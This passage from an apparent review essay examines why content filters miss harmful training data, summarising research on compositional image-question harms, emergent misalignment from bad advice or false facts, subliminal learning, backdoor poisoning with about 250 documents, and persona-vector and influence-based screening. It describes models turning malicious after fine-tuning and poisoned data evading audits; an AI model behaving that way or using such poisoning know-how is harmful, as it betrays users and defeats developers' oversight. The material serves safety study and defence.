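Llama Guard responds partly to the topic, as a query for "medical advice" would. GPT-4o separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, so this kind of context is a problem for concept scores but not for every filter.

Context can also change what a concept score means. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) predicted which harmful prompts a small Llama model would refuse by comparing a weighted sum of 75 sparse-autoencoder features with a threshold. The formula was right for 67.3% of new prompts, compared with 62.6% for always predicting a refusal. One feature responded both to requests for conspiracy stories and to the harmless task of extracting subject lines from company emails,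 but the formula had to give it the same weight in both contexts. The test covered one model's refusals rather than harm itself, and a more flexible formula might do better.

### Harm from innocuous parts

Suppose someone writes that they are freezing, asks for the warmest spot to put their hands, and attaches a photograph of an open fire. Neither the question nor the photograph is harmful, but a helpful answer would be. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) tried to build such pairs from everyday COCO photographs. They prompted a vision-language model to write a question for each photograph that sounded innocent but became harmful when paired with it. The model could decline, and further checks removed failed attempts.

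| Stage | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 122,218 |
| Model declined | 113,912 |
| Technical errors | 95 |
| Questions written | 8,211 |
| Rejected: the question sounded harmful by itself | 3,244 |
| Rejected: the picture did not clearly show the hazard | 908 |
| Rejected: the combination was harmless | 3,349 |
| Verified cases | 710 |

The 0.58% yield doesn't measure how common such pairs are in training data, because the model was told that most images were innocent and that it should decline when in doubt. The rejections are more informative for an auditor. Although the model was given the image and told what to look for, 91% of its questions failed a check.

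A query can describe any one of these pairs, for example as "open fire AND question about warming hands", but the auditor has to think of the pair first. With 1,000 concepts for pictures and 1,000 for questions, there are a million pairs to consider. She can't replace a list of pairs with one weighted sum. Another of Lee and colleagues' examples joins a person at the edge of a high roof with a request for encouragement to go to "a new world". A weighted sum with a threshold can't flag both this pair and the fire pair while passing the two harmless mixtures (the fire with the new-world question and the roof with the hands question), for the same reason that it can't express "both or neither". The auditor needs a separate "and" for each harmful pair, and her audit covers only the pairs on her list.

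### Harm through the effect on a model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with wrong answers in eight other fields. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

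An auditor who uses the query "advice AND wrong" to remove only the obvious mistakes leaves the subtle ones, which Wang and colleagues found caused slightly more misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice from which its creators had already removed everything that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. Between 16.7% and 35.0% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice from the same fields. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates, from 26.8% to 34.5%, for models trained on medical, financial and sports data.

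Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on false answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, which were harmless in themselves, unlike advice that could injure or ruin someone. As the arithmetic in the training data became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

They then taught a model single false facts, such as that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union. For each fact they generated two sets of answers. The "instructed" answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood, and the "immersive" answers came from a model whose instructions described a world in which it was true. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so both sets looked like ordinary replies and asserted the same thing. The instructed answers caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

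Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of any set and GPT-4o at most 1.25%, so neither filter gave any warning. A simple word-counting classifier could tell instructed from immersive answers with 89.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 59.6% on a fact missing from its training data, where guessing gives 50%. It had learned the wording that went with each fact rather than a general feature of the more harmful set.

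Misalignment after training on the instructed answers depended mainly on how strongly the model's internal state still marked the true fact as true, with a correlation of 0.96 across facts. This strength depends on the model as well as the data, so the same text may misalign one model but not another. No formula over the text alone can express that difference.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, removes even the false statements. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

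1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the cat, although it was trained only on numbers. In Nief and colleagues' own tests with the model's default instructions, a student whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the instructions in both training and testing identified the student as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. The filter in step 2 is stricter than any concept query because it guarantees that no training example mentions an animal.

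Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before each conversation. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the default instructions were used in training but no instructions were used in the test. Teacher and student must also start from the same model, so number lists from an unrelated model should be safe. These limits make accidental transmission less likely, but they don't help someone who has only the data, because the number lists are the same however a developer trains on them.

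A broader objection is that, according to Vetter and colleagues, language models wrote all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the model was slightly misaligned before training or slightly incoherent after it. Scraped web pages should therefore worry an auditor less than synthetic answers. But data from human sources can still change a model in ways that its content doesn't suggest. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on bird names from an 1838 book made it act like someone from the 19th century.

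### Harm from very few items

Someone who tampers with training data can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. None of their attacks with 100 documents succeeded. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors somewhat.

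For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus held about 155 million documents. An auditor would have to read about 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned one. A query with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would find about 238 of them, along with about 155,000 false alarms. To write such a query, she would need a concept to search for, and she doesn't know the trigger. The poisoned documents in this experiment contained gibberish, which a reader would notice, but she can't assume that other poisoned documents will.

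The effect of poisoned items can also depend on the clean items around them. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that did little or nothing by itself but created a backdoor when combined with clean data of the same kind. In one experiment with a harmless trait, the model never showed the trait after training on the poisoned examples alone, but after training on the same examples plus clean ones, it showed the trait in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger.

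Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between examples with the trigger and clean examples without it. If every training example contains the trigger, nothing links the new behaviour to the trigger in particular. An auditor who tests a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone may therefore find nothing wrong. Similarly, a filter that scores each item separately gives a poisoned example the same score whether the mixture containing it is harmless or dangerous.

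### Directions inside the model

One reply to all this is to stop looking for concepts in the content and look at how a model responds to it. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and traits such as malice or flattery correspond to directions among them. Chen and colleagues named these directions persona vectors in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extract them as follows:

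1. Write two opposite instructions, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. Have the model respond to the same prompts under both. They used 20 prompts and five wordings of each instruction.
3. Have another model score the responses, and keep those that are coherent and show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the activations over each group of responses, and subtract the second average from the first.

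Vectors extracted from the open model OLMo-3 after 0.22% of pretraining could still push the finished model towards the trait. This suggests that an auditor could extract a vector from an early version of a model and use it on later versions, although pushing a model towards a trait is a different task from detecting suspicious data.

To screen training data, Chen and colleagues used the projection difference. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula:

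projection difference = v · (a(x, y) - a(x, y′))

Here v is the persona vector, x is a prompt in the training data, y is the answer the data supplies, and y′ is the answer the model would have given on its own. The function a returns the average activations for a prompt and answer. These invented numbers show why the model's own answer matters.

| Training example | Projection of the supplied answer | Projection of the model's own answer | Difference |
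|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a cruel villain | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Reckless financial advice | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Sound financial advice | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The story scores highest on malice, but training on it changes the model little because the model would have written a similar story anyway. Training on the reckless advice would make the model more malicious.

In the experiments with false facts, the GPT-4o filter flagged almost nothing, but in projections onto persona vectors, both the instructed and the immersive answers scored higher than matching true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. These scores did not predict which set would do more harm, since the two sets scored about equally but the instructed one misaligned the model more. Only a vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness, separated the two sets for every fact that Villegas-Suarez and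 colleagues checked. They suspect that it picked up the obedient tone of answers written under orders, which other harmful data may not share.

A model's activations can also reflect harm that arises from a combination of inputs. Lee and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful pairs of pictures and questions, then compared its activations for each harmful pair with those for versions in which they had swapped the picture, the question or both. Using standard methods, they found directions in the activations that identified the harmful pairs with an AUC of up to 99% on held-out items. The harmless versions shared a picture or a question with the harmful one, so neither part alone could have identified the harmful pairs. An auditor needs labelled pairs to find such a direction, and if the harm is rare, even an AUC of 99% produces many false alarms.

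### Estimating what an example does

A projection measures what an example resembles in the model's activations, and only indirectly what training on it would do. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect itself. They normally ask how a training example changed the model's response to one test prompt, and Kowal and colleagues object that this tends to pick out examples that share words with the prompt. Concept Influence asks instead how the example changed the activation along a persona vector or another concept direction:

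influence of example z = g(v) · H⁻¹ g(z)

g(z) is the direction in which training on z pushes the model's weights. g(v) is the direction that would most increase the activation along v for a test prompt. If the two agree, training on z strengthens the trait. H⁻¹ corrects for the fact that some changes to the weights alter the model's performance much more than others.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad: strange opinions, insecure code, wrong medical advice or faulty arithmetic. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential, retrained the model and measured how malicious its answers were. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Projections did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as opinions and medical advice did. On arithmetic, plain projection (without subtracting the model's own answer)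 sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because content filters also fail on data that looks unrelated to the harm.

The better results take much more computing. These are the times for 1,000 examples.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |

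At these rates, on the same hardware, plain projection would take about 100 days to process 155 million examples, and Concept Influence would take almost six years. These estimates exclude computing H⁻¹. Plain projection needs only the original model, while Concept Influence needs a model that has already trained on the data. Concept Influence can therefore identify harmful examples before a second training run, but it can't screen data before the first.

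Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that plain projection ranked safest gave a malice score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. A filter that discards 95% of a dataset is very cautious, though, and the result doesn't show that the discarded conversations were harmful.

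### Whether a similarity and a threshold remain

Kowal and colleagues' derivation shows how close these methods are to a concept query. Replacing H and a second matrix in the formula with the identity matrix reduces Concept Influence to approximately the projection difference. Dropping the term for the model's own answer then leaves v · a(x, y), a dot product between a concept vector and a vector for the item, like the score that CLIP assigns to an image. Concept Influence also measures how well two vectors agree, but its vectors describe changes to the model instead of content.

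An auditor must still choose a cut-off score for removing data, and the scores are no more comparable across datasets than CLIP's are across concepts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected 20 sets of false answers onto their vectors before training. Within each subject, the dishonesty score rose with how wrong the answers were (a median rank correlation of 0.80). Across all 20 sets, the correlation between that score and the misalignment caused by training was only 0.05, and even the most wrong sports answers scored below zero. For a Machiavellianism vector, the correlation was 0.78, but an auditor wouldn't have known beforehand which vector to trust. She also has to name the traits in advance, so a vector for malice may not reveal that a dataset would give a model a preference for cats.

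A high score doesn't prove that a document will affect the model either. Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated features that can make a model misaligned when researchers amplify them. The top documents were about villains, domination and harmful power, but training on them did not reliably misalign a model. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the text mattered as well as its subject, so an auditor who deleted the top documents would remove a lot of fiction but might not reduce the risk much.

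A developer can also examine the model after training. Wang and colleagues found that a "toxic persona" feature was active in every misaligned model they studied, and that it was sometimes detectable before the model's answers showed a problem. But by then the developer has already paid for the training run, and the test may miss a backdoor unless the prompts contain its trigger.
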